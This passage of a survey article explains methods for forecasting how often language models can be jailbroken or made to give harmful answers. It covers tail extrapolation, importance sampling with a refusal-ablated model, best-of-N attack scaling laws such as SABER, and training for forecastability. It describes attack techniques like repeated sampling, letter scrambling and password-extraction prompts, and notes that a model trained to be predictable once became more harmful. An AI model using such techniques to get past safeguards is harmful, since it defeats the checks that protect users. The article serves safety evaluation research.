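
The forecasts concern how reliably the worst query works, not how severe its answers would be.

The same five steps could forecast severity, with the logarithm of harm as the score. If severity follows a power law, the logarithm has an exponential tail, and the slope of the fitted line is −α. But ten points are far too few to estimate α precisely. Even with the Hill estimator, an α of 1.25 estimated from ten values has a 95% interval from about 0.5 to 2.0, so a hundredfold increase in trials could multiply the typical maximum by anything from 10 to 10,000. A forecast of probability doesn't have this problem because a probability can't exceed 100%.

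The attackers in the experiment also did not adapt. A model wrote all the queries from a fixed instruction, without seeing which ones had nearly worked, and the test and deployment queries came from the same source. Jones and colleagues say that adversaries may adjust to the model, which their study did not examine. Human attackers did adjust during Anthropic's public demonstration.

The forecasts reached at most three orders of magnitude beyond the test set. Forecasting from 1,000 test queries to the billions that popular models receive each day would mean reaching six or more orders of magnitude beyond it. The researchers expect the trend to hold that far, but checking would require generating billions of queries.

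### When the test set misses a kind of query

Schwarzer and Niekum, at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, worked out where the errors of the line fit come from. They identify three sources.

One is chance variation in the ten highest scores. It tends to make forecasts too high when they use the fractions i/(m + 1). This may explain why about two-thirds of the forecasts by Jones and colleagues were overestimates.

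Curvature is another source of error. The forecast will be too low if the true tail is heavier than exponential on the transformed scale, and too high if it is lighter.

The most dangerous error occurs when deployment contains a rare kind of query that the test set lacks, because the line then describes only the common kinds. Suppose one prompt in 100 million makes a model comply with something it should refuse. A test of a million prompts would probably contain no such prompt, while 10 billion prompts in deployment would contain about 100. It may be impossible to tell from the other prompts' scores how dangerous these are.

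Schwarzer and Niekum also tested the method on real user prompts that had been flagged as toxic, scoring each by the probability that the model's reply began with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example they chose to illustrate a large error, it was too low by 1.8 orders of magnitude, even though the deployment set was only about eight times the size of the test set. Jones and colleagues' prompts all came from one model following one instruction, so they were probably much more alike than prompts from real people.

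No formula can recover information missing from the test set, so Schwarzer and Niekum changed the model instead. They repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small test set and a large deployment set, forecast the highest deployment scores, and trained the model to reduce the forecast error.

This could easily backfire, because a model can also become predictable by consistently giving harmful responses. In one run without safeguards, the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest chance of a harmful response rose from about 11% to over 50%. The main version of the method therefore blocks the part of each update that would raise a prompt's risk score.

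They tested it on a small model told to keep a password secret while prompts tried to extract it. Optimized attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts, so a test set of 44 usually contained none and a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. On passwords not used in training, the method cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. Training the model only to leak less cut that error by a factor of less than 6, but both kinds of training made the worst leak far less likely.

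The gains were smaller on the real toxic prompts. The first attempts at training ruined the models' replies, but a gentler version preserved them, cut the squared error of the forecasts by a factor of 3.2, and improved the forecasts for 33 of 40 held-out sets of prompts. All the trained models had at most 8 billion parameters. Training a model against a risk score can also make that score a worse measure of real risk, so Schwarzer and Niekum recommend checking the result with measurements not used in the training.

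The password experiment also shows how much a change of attackers can affect forecasts. The original model's squared forecast error more than quadrupled when the test set contained only the mildest kind of prompt and the deployment set contained the others. Training with the same split corrected this, but that training required samples of the deployment prompts, which a developer facing new attackers doesn't have.

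### Measuring the probability of rare answers

Jones and colleagues relied on the probability of one specific sentence because ordinary sampling takes so many samples. Wu and Hilton (2025) point out in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that n samples are bad at detecting probabilities below 1/n. Measuring an elicitation probability of 0.2% with a standard error of 0.04 percentage points takes about 12,500 answers to a single query.

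In April 2026, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* described a less compute-intensive method that uses an unsafe version of the model. The researchers create this version by finding a pattern in the model's internal activity that is associated with refusing, and partly removing it. The altered model often gives harmful answers. To correct for the alteration, they use importance sampling, which weights each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one.

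For example, suppose the altered model gives 200 harmful answers out of 1,000, and each is 2,000 times less probable under the original model. The original model's estimated rate of harmful answers is then (200/2,000)/1,000, or 1 in 10,000. Ordinary sampling would need 10,000 answers to find one harmful answer on average.

If the altered model behaves too differently from the original, a few answers with very large weights dominate the estimate and make it unreliable. The researchers therefore searched for the mildest useful alteration, and sometimes let the altered model write only the first few words before the original wrote the rest. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

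They also showed that trying each request only once can miss much of a model's harmful behavior. They put 313 harmful requests to five open-weight models without a jailbreak. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most probable next word, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When they sampled 10,000 answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

Small changes in wording had a very large effect on the estimated probability of a harmful answer. The researchers had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more persuasive. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated probability rose from about 1 in 8 million to 28% in the worst rewording. So a precise estimate for one query is a poor guide to another, even one with the same meaning.

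The researchers used their estimates for 30% of the rewordings to predict the worst cases among the other 70%, and the predictions were accurate. This was a much easier task than the one Jones and colleagues attempted, because rewordings of the same request could appear in both groups and the second group was only about twice the size of the first. The prediction also used the observed distribution without fitting a tail, so it could not forecast a query worse than the worst one measured. The two methods would work better together. Importance sampling would estimate the elicitation probabilities, and the line fit would extrapolate from them.

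Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, also use an unsafe version of a model, but extrapolate from it. They mix its word-by-word predictions with those of the original in varying proportions, measure how often each mixture complies with a harmful request, and extend the trend to the unmixed original. The logarithm of the compliance rate fell roughly linearly as the share of the original rose. They tested the method on Qwen 3 4B, using prompts that had produced no harmful answer in 100 tries. It predicted which of these would produce one within 100,000 tries about as well as ordinary sampling with up to 30 times as many answers. The linear trend is an empirical finding from one small model and might not hold for others.

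### Forecasting success over many attempts

An attacker may care less about the worst single query than about whether a harmful request will eventually succeed. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) present SABER, a method for forecasting what share of a fixed set of requests will succeed at least once if an attacker tries each one N times.

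Each request has its own chance of success per attempt. SABER assumes that these chances follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and fits it to the number of successes and attempts for each request. For large N, the share of requests still unbroken is then proportional to N^(−s), where s describes how many requests have a chance close to zero. If the testers have already made n attempts at each request,

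unbroken share after N attempts ≈ unbroken share after n attempts × (n/N)^s

Suppose 40% of requests remain unbroken after 100 attempts each, and s is 0.25. After 1,000 attempts, the unbroken share is 0.40 × 10^(−0.25), or 22%. The hardest requests determine the result, because the easy ones are broken early.

Feng and colleagues tested SABER on 159 harmful requests with three kinds of automated attack, two target models and two automated judges. They used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate after 1,000. The mean error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method that assumes each request will keep succeeding at the rate observed so far. The simpler method wrongly treats a request with no successes in 100 attempts as one that can never succeed.

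SABER was most accurate where nearly every request eventually succeeded. Its mean error was 0.8 percentage points in the six combinations where the true success rate after 1,000 attempts was above 97%, and 2.5 points in the other six. Its largest error was 6 points. Its predictions were too low in 9 of the 12 combinations and too high in only 2, so a developer should assume that they slightly understate the success rate.

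SABER doesn't need many requests. Its mean error was 1.7 points with 159 requests, 2.1 with 80 and 2.9 with 40. Feng and colleagues also found that the ranking of attacks can change with the number of attempts. On GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that just scrambled letters and capitals did worse than a trained attacker model on the first attempt, but better by the fifteenth.

Success may also grow faster than a power law allows. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, give a more general formula for the share still unbroken after k attempts:

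unbroken share ≈ C · k^(−ν) · e^(−μk)

Here C, ν and μ are constants that depend on the model and the attack. If some requests are almost perfectly safe, μ is zero and the formula reduces to a power law. If the attack gives even the hardest request some minimum chance of success, μ is positive and the unbroken share eventually shrinks exponentially. With a minimum chance of 1% per attempt, the exponential factor alone is less than 0.005% after 1,000 attempts.

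Halder and colleagues found behaviour close to a power law for a stronger model, GPT-Turbo-4.5, even under attack. For the much smaller Llama-3.2-3B, adding specially constructed text to the request produced the faster exponential pattern. A developer that tested such a model only without the added text could greatly underestimate how quickly repeated attempts succeed.

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes both patterns, arguing that the exponent of the power law drifts upward as attempts accumulate and that the exponential pattern may result from using a limited set of requests. Any finite set has a hardest request, and once only that one is left, the unbroken share must fall exponentially, even if a larger set would behave differently. If the exponent does drift upward, forecasts that hold it fixed will be too low, as SABER's usually were.

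### What a campaign would have to record

None of these methods works on a result such as "no universal jailbreak in 100,000 attempts". The table compares the data they need with the data a campaign normally records.

| Method | What it forecasts | What it needs | What a campaign normally records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line fit (Jones and colleagues) | How reliably the worst of many more queries would work | At least 100 queries from one fixed source, each with a measured elicitation probability | Queries that testers tried once or a few times and adapted as they went |
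| Importance sampling (*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*) | How often one query gets a harmful answer | The model's weights and an unsafe version of the model | Answers only, since outside testers rarely have the weights |
| SABER (Feng and colleagues) | The share of requests broken after N attempts each | Successes and independent attempts for each request | Often only totals for all requests |
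| Forecastability training (Schwarzer and Niekum) | How risky the worst prompt would be after retraining | The ability to retrain the model, and large sets of prompts with risk scores | Nothing comparable |

FAR.AI's leaderboard came closer than most, because the researchers tried each of 1,000 random candidates from one fixed source on 40 requests. A candidate's success rate on those requests could serve as its elicitation probability. That might be enough to fit a line for Grok and Gemini, but most candidates may have scored zero on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and the method needs ten near misses to fit. In that case, the researchers would have to sample many more answers to each candidate.

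Most campaigns could make such forecasts possible by recording more data:

- A few hundred queries drawn at random from a fixed source, kept separate from the attacks that testers improve as they learn. Without these, nobody can say what larger sample a forecast refers to.
- Repeated answers to each of these queries. A query that works 1% of the time has a 37% chance of producing no harmful answer in 100 tries. Jones and colleagues suggest saving money by stopping early on queries that are unlikely to be among the riskiest.
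- The number of attempts and successes for every request, including the requests that nobody broke.
- The technique behind each query. If several techniques appear only once, a forecast from the highest scores is likely to be too low.
- A severity score for each success, on a scale proportional to harm, because all four methods in the table forecast only probabilities.
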